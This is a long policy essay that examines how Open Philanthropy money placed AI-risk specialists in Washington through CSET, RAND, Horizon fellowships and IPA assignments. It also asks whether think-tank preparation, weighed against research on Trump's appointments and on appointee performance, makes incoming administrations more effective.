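Open Philanthropy gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Many of the movement's followers worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $55 million over five years to start Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET's founding director was Jason Matheny, who had run the intelligence agencies' research organisation. *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, published by Open Philanthropy, gives the reasons for the grant. The foundation thought national security officials paid too much attention to technological superiority and too little to accidents.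 It considered Matheny "unusually attentive to risks from emerging technologies", and would have to reconsider its support if he left. One of CSET's goals was to prepare staff and students for important policy jobs. The foundation also worried that CSET might draw attention to AI too soon and provoke premature regulation.

Two more grants in 2021, of $8 million and $38.9 million, brought the total to about $102 million. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) gives $97 million for 2019 to 2021, probably by adding the first grant to a $42 million increase that CSET announced. The money was meant to last until 2025, or roughly $15 million a year. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) raised about $15 million in 2021 for its work on all subjects.

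CSET did prepare people for government. By its third year, former staff were working at the National Security Council, at the White House science office and in Congress. Matheny himself held several senior White House posts between March 2021 and June 2022. He hired Ben Buchanan, who ran CSET's work on cybersecurity and AI, and Buchanan became one of the main designers of the chip export controls. The foundation made its $38.9 million grant after Matheny left, so it evidently still liked CSET's direction.

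Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in early 2021. Anthropic later supported the chip controls, which some critics see as a conflict of interest. The dates don't fit the idea that the company was behind the policy. Open Philanthropy funded CSET two years before that round, and the Anthropic letter that the Washington Examiner cites went to the Trump administration in 2025, long after the first controls. But Moskovitz did have a financial interest in an AI company while people from a centre he had funded were making AI policy. In 2025 he moved the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

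### How the government borrows an expert

Buchanan entered the White House on an Intergovernmental Personnel Act assignment, a temporary posting that lets a federal agency borrow an expert from a university, another government or certain non-profits. A company can't lend its staff this way. OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, a guide from the government's personnel office, sets out the steps:

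1. The expert must have held a career position at the home organisation for at least 90 days.
2. The agency and the home organisation sign an agreement on the expert's duties, the length of the posting and who pays. The personnel office doesn't have to approve it.
3. The expert either takes a temporary federal appointment or goes "on detail", which means remaining an employee of the home organisation.
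4. For an expert on detail, the home organisation usually keeps paying the salary and benefits. The agency reimburses all, some or none of the cost.
5. The assignment lasts up to two years, and the agency can extend it for two more. It ends at once if the expert stops working for the home organisation.

Georgetown paid Buchanan's salary while he worked at the White House, and the government reimbursed the university at the end of each month, according to records that the Washington Examiner obtained. So taxpayers covered his salary, even though Open Philanthropy had supplied nearly all of CSET's money.

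That arrangement is common. GAO's *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022), an audit for Congress, reviewed 53 agreements at four agencies and found that the agencies most often reimbursed all or most of the cost. The Energy Department wanted home organisations to pay at least 15 per cent of it, while NASA dropped a similar rule because most of its partner universities couldn't afford it. The sample was small and left out the White House, so fellows there may have had different terms. When an agency reimburses nothing, the home organisation's funders are in effect paying someone to work in government.

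Federal ethics law bars borrowed experts from working on matters in which they or their home organisation have a financial interest, and the four agencies checked these experts' finances in the same way as those of permanent staff. But the rules generally don't cover investments held by the home organisation's donors. Buchanan would have had to stay out of a decision on a grant to Georgetown, but Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic did not by themselves bar Buchanan from decisions about that company.

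### Cruz's letters

In July 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the Commerce Department, the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the Transportation Department to ask who had done the work required by Joe Biden's AI order. The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published his letter to Commerce. The order required more than 100 actions from agencies, and by April 2024 the White House had reported that they had finished everything due within 180 days, although they had hired only 150 people for AI jobs. Cruz suspected that outside groups had lent them staff.

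Cruz cited press reports that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had helped pay for people in the White House science office. He also cited a *New York Post* report that Moskovitz was paying the salaries of fellows at the National Security Council and the Defense and Commerce departments. Cruz concluded that "large AI technology companies are influencing the Biden administration's AI policy from the inside". He gave the agencies two weeks to list everyone they had borrowed and send him copies of the agreements.

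It was reasonable to ask for the lists. GAO had already found that the personnel office lacked complete data and didn't know how often agencies used the programme. The office rejected GAO's recommendation to fix this. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) also reported that technology executives had helped fund dozens of science jobs under Biden, so the practice Cruz described was real.

Cruz's conclusion went further than his evidence. Schmidt and Moskovitz had made their money in technology and still had investments in it, but that doesn't make their donations the work of "large AI technology companies". He also named two officials who had earlier worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, without showing that either company was still paying them. As he acknowledged, agencies could have met the deadlines by giving existing staff extra duties. He didn't identify anything in Biden's order that a funder had asked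 for.

Buchanan responded two years later, telling the Washington Examiner that he had taken leave from his professorship, had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules", and had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that Trump had also used the programme to hire AI experts. Buchanan's response is a good answer to an accusation of rule-breaking, but it doesn't settle whether the rules themselves allow too much, which was part of Cruz's complaint.

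Cruz had more evidence in the case of RAND, which Matheny now leads. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) reports that in September 2024 he asked Matheny to explain RAND's part in drafting Biden's AI order. Matheny had told colleagues at an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and an executive action due the following week. Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reports that Open Philanthropy gave RAND $15.5 million in spring 2023 for research on AI and biosecurity, to spend at Matheny's discretion.

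This is probably the closest documented link between the foundation's money and the text of a government policy, but it doesn't show that the money changed RAND's conclusions. A RAND spokesman told Bordelon that strict guidelines stop funders from influencing its analysis. A spokesman would be expected to say this, and outsiders can't easily check it.

### Horizon's fellowships

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that began in 2022 with Open Philanthropy's support, places specialists in AI and biotechnology in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) describes the terms for the 2027 group. Fellows train part-time for about three months, learning how the government works and how to write a policy memo, before choosing which offices to approach. Horizon helps with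 introductions and interviews. Once an office accepts them, Horizon pays their salary and the office directs their work.

Horizon's base salary is $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows. Junior fellows may only join think tanks, and their placements last six months. The others last a year, and fellows may be able to renew once. By Horizon's own count, more than 90 per cent of its alumni have moved into full-time policy or government jobs. The new senior level is for people with 12 or more years of experience. It could suit a former official, though even with a renewal the pay would last two years, half of a presidential term.

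Offices accept fellows partly because they have few specialists of their own. In October 2026 no House member seemed to employ anyone who worked only on AI (Irwin 2026, *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*). Moran, a Republican, was about to become the first to do so. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, told Bordelon that he hoped Congress and the agencies would one day have enough experts to make such programmes unnecessary.

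Tax filings record $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Good Ventures, another of Moskovitz and Tuna's foundations, gave $11.8 million. The National Philanthropic Trust gave $7.5 million and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation gave $6.5 million. Both manage donor-advised funds, in which a donor gives money to a sponsoring charity and recommends where it should go. The public filing names the sponsoring charity but not the donor, so outsiders can't tell who originally gave nearly half of the recorded money.

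Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thinks congressional fellows shouldn't work on issues their funder has an interest in. Some have come close. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* found that one fellow had supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another had researched them at the Bureau of Industry and Security. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a fellow and later introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority in buying advanced chips. His office didn't answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill.

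Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions, doesn't screen applicants for their beliefs and leaves fellows' work to their hosts. Some fellows have published essays against heavy regulation of AI or against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI. The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and even the Heritage Foundation has taken on Horizon fellows.

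In August 2022, when Open Philanthropy was still setting up the fellowship, its description of the programme referred to candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". The same description welcomed ideological diversity and didn't require any particular worldview. Horizon's own page about the fellowship no longer had the phrase when Bordelon looked in 2023. The phrase suggests the first recruits were more likely than other technical experts to worry about catastrophe, even if nobody told them what to write once they reached Congress.

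The association with effective altruism may hurt these fellows politically. Forlini (2026) reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that by September 2026 the Trump administration was attacking the movement for promoting AI "doom", while critics of the administration called this a distraction from growing public concern about AI. A fellowship that helps someone get a first job in Congress could therefore count against them under a later Republican president.

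### Industry money in elections

AI companies and investors have their own ways of paying for influence. They hire former officials directly, and they fund two rival political networks.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz help fund Leading the Future, a super PAC. Its Democratic-facing affiliate, Think Big, pushes for federal rules that would override stronger state laws, according to Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks political money. On the other side, Public First Action supports AI safeguards and has received $20 million from Anthropic. In July 2026 it announced a $15 million project to win over conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

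In Alex Bores's 2026 congressional primary, Leading the Future spent more than $7.6 million against him because of the RAISE Act, his New York AI safety law, according to Gioino. Public First Action spent money to help him. Outside groups spent more than $40 million in total, making it the most expensive House primary of the cycle. Bores lost, but with so much money spent, it is hard to say how much any one group affected the result.

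Both networks seem to spend their money on elections and persuasion rather than on fellowships or research posts where a future official could work while out of government. Public First has links to policy work through its founders, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation and Chris Stewart of AFPI's AI team, but there is no public sign that Anthropic's campaign donation pays for either group's research.

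Campaign money can still affect advice indirectly. A politician who has seen an ally face a $7.6 million campaign over a safety law may ask advisers for something milder. Donations to the House Democrats' AI commission raise a similar worry, as The Lever's review showed. Publishing a think tank's donor list would not reveal this kind of pressure, because it acts on the politicians who receive the advice.

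### What each side discloses

AFPI reported revenue of about $51 million for 2024. Heritage is larger, at roughly $100 million a year in recent tax filings. This money pays for work on subjects from immigration to taxes, so comparing it with CSET's budget is a poor way to judge how much each side spent on AI.

A 501(c)(3) must publish a tax return showing its revenue, its leaders' pay and the grants it makes, but it may withhold its donors' names. Private foundations have to list the groups they support, so the public can trace their gifts, but a person's direct gift to a think tank may not appear in any public record.

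| Organisation | Money on record | What outsiders can learn about donors |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | About $102 million from Open Philanthropy in grants from 2019 to 2021 | CSET lists donors by size of gift, and its main funder publishes individual grants |
| Horizon | $30.1 million in grants, 2022 to 2024 | Filings name the funders, but donor-advised funds conceal some original donors |
| AFPI | About $51 million in revenue, 2024 | The law doesn't require it to name donors |
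| Heritage | Roughly $100 million in revenue a year | The law doesn't require it to name donors |
| Leading the Future | More than $7.6 million on the Bores primary | Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission |
| Public First Action | $20 million from Anthropic | Anthropic's gift is public, but a 501(c)(4) generally need not name donors |

CSET's donors have competing interests. CSET's *Funding Policy* lists the Musk Foundation and Google's charity among those that gave between $1 million and $10 million. Microsoft and Scale AI gave smaller amounts. Nvidia, which loses sales when the government tightens export controls, gave less than $15,000. All of them gave far less than Open Philanthropy, so the variety of names makes CSET look less dependent on a single donor than it was in its early years.

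Critics of Open Philanthropy based much of their case on information that the foundation and its grantees had published. AFPI's tax returns don't contain enough information for an equally detailed account of its donors. Some of the institute's AI proposals, such as making companies disclose serious security incidents, would suit people worried about severe risk, while its opposition to heavy regulation would suit many technology companies. Outsiders don't know who pays for the AI team, so they can't check for a conflict of interest in either direction. The shortage of critical reports about AFPI's and Heritage's donors doesn't show that those donors have less influence than Open Philanthropy.

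### What would show that money changed advice?

The clearest proof that money shapes the advice would be a message from a funder asking for a different conclusion, followed by a report that reached it. No such case seems to have come to light at CSET, RAND or Horizon. CSET has told reporters that it has "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations. Such a policy is worth having, but a scholar could still quietly avoid a conclusion that might upset the main donor.

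A weaker sign that money shaped the advice would be an expert who changed position soon after new money arrived, with no new facts to explain it. Buchanan says he has spent his career trying to keep America ahead of China in AI and make the technology safe, and by that account he doesn't fit the pattern. A donor who chooses the right person has no need to interfere later, and, as the Washington Examiner pointed out, donors often support people who already agree with them. The 2019 grant was a clear example, since Open Philanthropy chose Matheny partly for his attention to risk.

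Another test is whether experts give advice that would cost a donor money. In 2023 Matheny recommended that the government license advanced AI development, and his RAND colleague Jeff Alstott sent a licensing proposal to about 40 congressional staff. That June Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". Experts funded by Open Philanthropy were therefore promoting a policy that Clark opposed, even though Moskovitz had backed his company.

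This counts against the simplest version of the charge, but it isn't decisive. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that licensing would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from smaller competitors, whatever their executives thought of it. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, argued that rules for the most advanced models would instead burden those companies and help start-ups. When informed people disagree about who would profit from a policy, it is hard to tell whether someone recommended it for profit.

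There is much better evidence that money affected which subjects experts studied. Open Philanthropy wanted more attention to severe AI risk, and paid for a research centre, a fellowship programme and much of RAND's work on the subject. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote Biden's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, feared that this would distract Congress from problems such as biased algorithms. He thought Congress might take up AI only once before losing interest. RAND replied that analysts could study both kinds of harm at once. They can, but a congressional office with one part-time AI adviser has to choose between them.

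The foundation probably didn't create the concern by itself. Trump's White House, which has no wish to please effective altruists, expressed the same concern in its 2025 action plan. Donors seem to have given Washington more people who understood these risks, and sooner. If the donors had cared more about jobs or privacy, the next president would have different specialists to choose from.

The government could make part of this easier to check by publishing each Intergovernmental Personnel Act agreement, with the share of the salary that the home organisation pays and the names of that organisation's largest donors. Agencies already keep the agreements. Publishing them would show how many assignees someone in Cruz's position had reason to worry about, and which of those assignees cost taxpayers nothing because a donor was paying.

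## Does keeping people in think tanks make the next administration better prepared?

Donald Trump's second term is fairly good evidence that outside preparation can help a president start faster. He nominated officials much more quickly in 2025 than in 2017, after three outside groups had spent years preparing lists and plans. It is harder to show that this made his administration better at governing. The groups count their own policy successes generously, and no researcher seems to have compared appointees who waited in think tanks with those who waited elsewhere.

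### Trump's fast start

The best figures come from Brookings, whose researchers compared the first year of Trump's second term with the first years of earlier presidents back to Ronald Reagan. They tracked nominees for posts that need a Senate vote and the most senior White House staff. The senior staff are hard to define because the White House publishes no complete, current list of them. The researchers started from lists that *National Journal* reporters had compiled after months of interviews with new administrations between 1981 and 2009, and used news coverage to extend them to Trump and Joe Biden.

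| | First term, 2017 | Second term, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People named during the transition | 72 | 163 |
| Nominations, January to March | Fewer than 50 | 289 |
| Nominations, rest of the year | About 350 | 165 |
| Nominations, whole year | 397 | 454 |
| Nominees confirmed in the first year | 248 | 352 |
| Senior White House staff who left their posts | A little over a third | Just under 30 per cent |

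Brookings gives the early 2017 figure only as less than a sixth of the 2025 one, so two of these entries are estimates.

On inauguration day in 2025, Trump sent the Senate 66 nominations. The previous high since 1981 was Biden's 36. But Trump's nominations fell every quarter that year, and he made 165 from April to December, compared with an average of 424 for presidents from Reagan to Biden. Over the whole year he made only 57 more than in 2017. If preparation explains the difference, it mostly led him to make nominations earlier rather than to make more of them.

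Trump also withdrew 54 nominees, about 12 per cent of the total. The next highest number was Biden's, at 14 in his first year. Brookings blames a White House personnel office that made mistakes and didn't vet people thoroughly. Some withdrawals had other causes. Trump withdrew Elise Stefanik's nomination to the United Nations, for example, because Republicans needed her vote in the House. Still, 54 is a lot for a team whose allies had spent years screening candidates. Those allies had screened heavily for loyalty, and a personnel office learns little from that about a candidate's finances or enemies in the Senate.

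### Did the administration run out of candidates?

These numbers would make sense if the outside groups had built up a stock of candidates and the administration had used most of it by April. Brookings credits the groups with recruiting, vetting and training possible appointees. Trump's team was slow to accept the government's own transition help, so that help probably doesn't explain the early speed. Barack Obama's transition also suggests that outside groups speed up early appointments. He had never been president, but he had the support of the Center for American Progress, and he named 130 people before taking office, far more than Trump did in 2016.

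The groups can't have supplied most of the nominees from their own staff, though. By May 2025 the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) claimed only 73 alumni across the administration, many of them presumably in jobs that need no Senate vote. Any large stock of candidates must have been names on a list, such as Project 2025's database. Comparing those lists with Trump's nominees would be the obvious way to settle the question, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

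Appointments that don't require Senate confirmation also fit this explanation poorly. According to the Partnership for Public Service, Trump placed more people in such posts in his first year back than any other modern president, and unusually fast. A team short of acceptable people should have struggled to fill those posts too. Perhaps they took candidates who might otherwise have been nominated for Senate-confirmed jobs. Or Trump may not have minded leaving some confirmed posts empty, since he often gave one trusted person several jobs. Sean Duffy, for instance, ran NASA for part of 2025 while he was transportation secretary.

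A simpler explanation for the fast start is that the president had held the office before. Krause and O'Connell (2016) argue in *Experiential Learning and Presidential Management of the U.S. Federal Bureaucracy* that presidents choose appointees better as they gain experience in office. Trump already knew which jobs mattered and which people had disappointed him. He brought back Stephen Miller, Michael Kratsios, Peter Navarro and others from his first term, and he needed little help from think tanks to find them. However, Krause and O'Connell were writing about presidents who learn while in office, and no modern president before Trump had returned after four years away.

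The Senate explains less of the early speed than one might expect, since Republicans controlled it in both 2017 and 2025, and senators confirm nominees rather than choose them. But senators made a large difference to how soon nominees were confirmed, and even a party with an excellent list can wait months to get its people into office. Until September 2025, the Senate had confirmed about as many of Trump's nominees as in the same part of his first term, although he had sent it far more. Republicans then changed the rules so that a single vote could approve any number of nominees below Cabinet level. The Senate confirmed 352 people that year, 224 of them after the change.

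The outside groups probably deserve some credit for the first quarter, but these data can't separate the effect of their work from the effect of Trump's own experience. A new Republican president with the same outside help would be a better test, as would a Democratic president in 2029.

Filling posts quickly does seem worthwhile. *Measuring the Impact of Appointee Vacancies* (2025) found that agencies with more vacancies in Senate-confirmed posts received lower performance ratings from federal executives. The relationship held even after the researchers accounted for partisan disagreement about which agencies did well. It is only a correlation, and badly run agencies may have more trouble attracting nominees.

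Early appointees also have to stay in their jobs. The Partnership for Public Service's *Quick exits* looked at appointees who did not need Senate confirmation and had left Trump's second administration. Nearly 45 per cent had served less than a year, and a quarter had lasted six months or less. Under Biden, only one in ten of those who left had gone within six months. Turnover among senior White House staff was lower than in 2017 but still higher than under any other president since Reagan.

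### Who counts the policy successes?

Think tanks also judge their preparation by how many of their proposals a president adopts. In May 2025 the America First Policy Institute announced that in his first 100 days Trump had "advanced or enacted, in whole or in part" more than 86 per cent of the 196 federal proposals in its *America First Agenda*. Eight months later, the institute's *America First in Action* (2026) put the figure above 90 per cent.

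The Heritage Foundation has been making such counts for much longer. *Reagan Given Passing Grade By Conservative Think tank* (White, 1981) reported that Heritage had counted action on 17 of 29 education proposals in Reagan's first year. In *Reagan and Heritage* (2004), Heritage put the total for his presidency at nearly two thirds of 2,000 proposals. A year into Trump's first term, it claimed 64 per cent of 334 proposals.

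Opponents of Project 2025 were the first to count how much of it had been carried out. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Project 2025 Executive Action Tracker* (2026), run with another progressive group, covers 532 proposals that agencies could carry out without Congress. Bloomberg Government's *Over Half of Project 2025 Now in Place, Heritage Foundation Says* (2026) reports that Heritage claimed in a June 2026 fundraising email that 53 per cent of the plan was in place.

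| Who counted | Proposals | Period | Share | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heritage | 29 on education | Reagan's first year | 58% | "Action taken" |
| Heritage | 2,000 | Reagan's presidency | Nearly two thirds | Adopted or attempted |
| Heritage | 334 | Trump's first year, 2017 | 64% | In the budget, in regulatory guidance, or under consideration |
| AFPI | 196 | First 100 days of 2025 | Over 86% | Advanced or enacted, in whole or in part |
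| Center for Progressive Reform | 532 domestic executive actions | First year of second term | 53% | Initiated or completed |
| Heritage | Project 2025 | To June 2026 | 53% | "Implemented" |

These definitions are broad enough to include a proposal that a president "attempted" without success or that an official considered and rejected. Education Week's *Excerpts from the Heritage 'Report Card'* (1981) prints the item-by-item assessment behind the education figure. Only six of the 29 entries begin with the word "accomplished", so the other 11 successes must have come from entries with different wording, and some of those are generous. Heritage's analyst wrote "Proposed" next to abolishing the Department of Education, and wrote that another item was not done, "but spirit of proposal accomplished".

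AFPI's announcement doesn't define "advanced" or give the status of each proposal. AFPI's book was also much more general than Heritage's, and general proposals are easier to advance. This may be why AFPI could claim 86 per cent after 100 days, while Heritage claimed 53 per cent of its plan after 17 months of the same administration.

The opponents' tracker is more open, since the center publishes its list of proposals, but its wording has varied too. In October 2025 the Center for Progressive Reform (2025) announced that the administration had completed 251 of the actions, but on another page it described the same 251 as fully or partially done. Its later figure of 53 per cent matches Heritage's exactly. The match is weak evidence that the figure is accurate, because both groups had reason to want a high number, the center to alarm its supporters and Heritage to raise money. Heritage's staff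 may also have taken the figure from the center, as they didn't answer Bloomberg Government's questions about it.

Adoption rates are too loose a measure to compare how well prepared Trump's two administrations were. Heritage counted 64 per cent adoption in his first year, 2017, and 53 per cent in 2025, even though Brookings describes the first transition as disorganised and short of outside support. *Trump, Project 2025 and the Dismantling of the Administrative State* (2025) also noted that the two terms seemed to be running at a similar pace. The books and the definitions differ, so the higher rate in 2017 isn't evidence that preparation hurts.

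### What would have happened anyway?

Even a careful count would include things the president meant to do anyway. AFPI's list of successes begins with building the border wall and making asylum seekers wait in Mexico, both policies from Trump's first term. Heritage cites Reagan's 1981 tax cut, but Reagan had campaigned on a similar cut before Heritage gave him its plan.

Specific, unusual proposals that the candidate had never mentioned would be better evidence, especially if the wording of a think tank's draft later appeared in an order. Russell Vought's work on Schedule F, the plan to make career officials easier to dismiss, comes close. But Trump had already ordered that policy in his first term, so Vought's think tank preserved an existing idea.

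A president might adopt a think tank's plan without hiring the people who wrote it. The Los Angeles Times' *In Washington's Marketplace of Ideas, Think Tanks Are the Strongest Sellers* reported in 1988 that the American Enterprise Institute had supplied more of Reagan's senior staff than Heritage, while Heritage claimed more policy victories.

Heritage's own review of 1981 suggests that the people matter a great deal. Heritage blamed the administration's shortcomings mainly on late appointments and on appointees who didn't accept Reagan's goals. It was happier with the Department of Education than with most agencies, and three of the nine people who wrote the plan's chapter on that department now worked there. One department is thin evidence, and Heritage was judging a chapter's success partly by whether the department had hired people like those who wrote it. Still, it is odd that a lack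 of suitable people caused so many problems if the plan was as useful as Heritage later claimed.

### Do experienced appointees perform better?

Political scientists have studied how well appointees run federal programmes, mostly with data from George W. Bush's budget office. Its examiners and agency staff graded each programme from 0 to 100 by answering 25 to 30 yes-or-no questions about its purpose, planning, management and results. The questions about results counted for half the grade.

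Lewis (2007), in *Testing Pendleton's Premise*, matched 614 of these programmes to the 245 bureau chiefs who ran them and collected the chiefs' biographies. After using regressions to control for the programmes' type, budget and political origins, he found that programmes under political appointees scored five to six points lower than those under career managers. That gap is the same as the difference between the 10th and 5th percentiles of scores.

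His findings about background matter more for a party that is out of power. Chiefs who had worked in the same bureau before they led it scored four to five points higher, nearly as much as the gap between appointees and career managers. Chiefs with ten more months in the post scored about two points higher. Business experience and jobs in other departments made no measurable difference. Earlier work in Congress or the White House helped only with giving a programme a clear purpose and design.

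Lewis therefore recommended "in-and-outers", people who have held similar positions in an earlier administration. A policy bench is supposed to supply such people. David Hayes, who was deputy interior secretary under both Bill Clinton and Obama, is a clear example. But only a quarter of the Senate-confirmed chiefs in Lewis's data had worked in their bureau before. *Quick exits* found that in each of the last three administrations, about 70 per cent of early appointees to posts that don't need Senate confirmation had never worked for the federal government.

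The result on earlier experience may not be solid. Five years later, *The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance* (Gallo and Lewis, 2012) repeated the exercise with 1,016 programmes and found that earlier work in the same bureau made no clear difference. Longer tenure still helped, but less. The study also found that programmes under appointees from the president's campaign or party scored 9 to 13 points lower than those under other appointees. Only 16 managers came from the campaign or party, so a few bad ones could have affected the result a great deal.

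The scores are open to doubt. In a survey of career officials who had taken part in the grading, fewer than one in five thought the scores almost always or generally reflected real differences between programmes. The gap remained when Gallo and Lewis reran their comparison using only agencies where most officials thought the scores reflected real differences at least some of the time.

This research applies only indirectly to think tanks. Lewis didn't record whether anyone had spent time at one, and many of the people waiting to return to government have both government and campaign experience, which seem to have opposite effects. The scores also measured how well managers ran existing programmes. An AI appointee at the Commerce Department is more likely to write a new export rule, and a good manager of grants might be bad at that. The safest lesson for a party is probably to send people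 back to offices they know and keep them there longer than the 20 months that Lewis's Senate-confirmed chiefs averaged.

### Loyalty and knowledge

Critics of partisan preparation worry that it selects for loyalty over competence. *Loyalty-Competence Trade-Offs for Top U.S. Federal Bureaucratic Leaders* used data on 1,372 appointees, from Jimmy Carter's presidency to George W. Bush's, to estimate what presidents gave up when they chose loyal people. Presidents gave up much more knowledge of the policy area than managerial skill, and the pattern was stronger for top posts than for the deputies below them.

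Patronage can do harm in a crisis. Hollibaugh and colleagues (2014) cite the federal emergency agency's response to Hurricane Katrina and the American occupation authority in Iraq as examples. The Partnership for Public Service makes a milder complaint about Trump's second term. It accepts that many appointees bring valuable expertise, but thinks agencies suffer when most of their leaders got their jobs through political loyalty.

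Defenders of hiring for loyalty answer that an expert who works against the president is no use to him. American Compass, a conservative think tank, argues that Trump's first-term agency heads often found their own appointees undermining them. In its view, the administration had plenty of "heavyweights" and "experts" but too few people committed to its agenda. Brookings' *Why Not the Best?* traces the same concern to Richard Nixon, who told his cabinet not to expect undivided loyalty from officials with a different philosophy of government.

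Both sides have a point, but the number of available experts matters more than either usually acknowledges. If a field has thousands of experts, a president can demand loyalty and still find a good one. AI risk has far fewer, so the same demand rules out most of the candidates. A party that trains specialists while it is out of office will less often have to choose between loyalty and expertise, because more people will have both. The Republican-aligned groups trained few AI specialists between 2021 and 2024, and Trump hired Dean Ball, the main drafter of his AI plan, from outside them.

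### Allies, secrecy and elections

People who wait in a partisan think tank spend years among colleagues who agree with them. Chandler Myers, an Air Force officer who wrote about this for the Army War College while Biden was president, thinks this environment makes scholars less curious about other views and more convinced of their own. He wants think tanks to hire more people from the other side and publish how many they employ. He also wants the White House to accept recommendations only from bipartisan or non-partisan institutions.

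Myers compares the quality of the advice only by pointing out that non-partisan think tanks do well in a university's rankings. His last proposal would also be hard to defend to voters who had just elected a president with a partisan programme. But the problem he describes is real. Brookings suggests that Trump's senior staff may have quarrelled less in 2025 because they held similar views, and people who seldom quarrel may also miss mistakes. Democratic AI specialists are somewhat protected from this because many work at universities and non-partisan think tanks, where they meet people who disagree.

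Publishing a plan would let outsiders find its errors, but it also lets opponents campaign against it, as they did against Heritage's Project 2025 in 2024. Tevi Troy, who otherwise criticizes partisan think tanks, puts much of the blame on Trump's campaign. He told NPR, in *Trump has rolled out many of the Project 2025 policies* (2026), that the campaign could have treated the plan as a normal think tank product and promised to look at it after the election, and that disavowing it made it "more radioactive".

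He may be right that the denials kept the story going. But Bloomberg Government reports that polls found the plan deeply unpopular before Trump distanced himself from it, and a calm answer wouldn't have changed what was in the book. In the autumn of 2025, back in office, Trump boasted of meeting Vought, "he of PROJECT 2025 Fame".

AFPI avoided much of this trouble by keeping its draft orders private, but that meant few people outside its circle could check them. This seems a poor tradeoff for an AI plan, because a technical mistake in an export rule or a testing requirement is easy to miss, and the people most likely to notice it may work for companies, universities or the other party. A party could publish the technical parts early, since voters will pay them little attention, and keep its lists of names private.

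### Which AI knowledge will last until 2029?

AI plans go out of date faster than most policy plans. A proposal to turn a federal programme into grants to the states would have made about as much sense in 1984 as in 1980. But AFPI finished the *America First Agenda* in July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it could hardly have planned for the debate that followed. A plan finished in December 2026 will be about two years old on inauguration day in 2029, roughly as old as ChatGPT was when Trump returned to office.

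There seems to be no research on how fast AI policy knowledge goes out of date, but two cases suggest that some of it can within a year. The Commerce Department had to rewrite its first rule on chip exports to China after a year, once Nvidia had found a way round it. Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report on models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Within a year OpenAI had shown that a model could also improve by using more computing power when answering, which made the amount used in training a less reliable measure of what a model could do.

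The facts that go out of date fastest include what the best models can do, which tests they still fail, and which chips China needs. Someone who left government in January 2025 and stopped following AI would be little help with any of these in 2029.

Legal knowledge stays useful longer than knowledge of current AI models. The Commerce Department can restrict chip exports under a 2018 law, which will still apply in 2029 unless Congress changes it. Under Biden, the federal testing centre, CAISI, could examine unreleased models only with the companies' agreement. An official who knows what the law allows can tell which policies a president can order on the first day and which need companies' agreement or a new law. The skill of drafting a rule that will survive a lawsuit also doesn't depend on the latest model.

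Knowledge of how agencies work also usually lasts, and it may explain why Lewis's returning bureau chiefs did better. But it stays useful only if the agency remains roughly the same, and Trump has already reorganised several of the offices that handle AI. Officials who return in 2029 may have to unlearn some of what they know about the old structure, and many of the career staff who could have helped them will have gone.

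Specialists also know how to find things out. Someone who has tested models can design a new test when the old one stops being useful, and can tell when a company's reassuring result came from weak testing. People keep this skill by practising it, so a fellowship spent evaluating new models probably preserves more of it than one spent defending a policy from 2024.

All this favours keeping people over writing long books. Specialists can revise their opinions when a new model comes out, but a published chapter stays the same. A written plan can still be useful if it separates the parts that will last from those that won't. It might specify which office should require safety tests, under what law, and what happens when a model fails. Specialists could then set the exact threshold during the transition, using current figures.

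Trump's experience suggests that an administration can recover from a late start on AI. His advisers wrote most of their AI plan after he took office and published it six months later, and it dealt with severe risk more seriously than anything AFPI or Heritage had prepared. Whether the next president can spare six months depends on how fast the technology is moving by then. If AI systems are helping to build their successors, as some Democrats fear, a plan could be out of date before the administration finishes it.

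A new administration could also hire people from AI companies, though critics worry that they will favour their old employers. In *Going Into Government*, Hübert, Rezaee and Colner (2021) use a mathematical model to argue that hiring them can instead reduce those companies' influence. In the model, each policy has a political position and a level of quality. A government that can't produce good policy by itself has to accept help from an interest group, which asks in return for a policy closer to its own position. When an expert leaves the group for a government job, the government can do more of the work itself, so it has less reason to make concessions.

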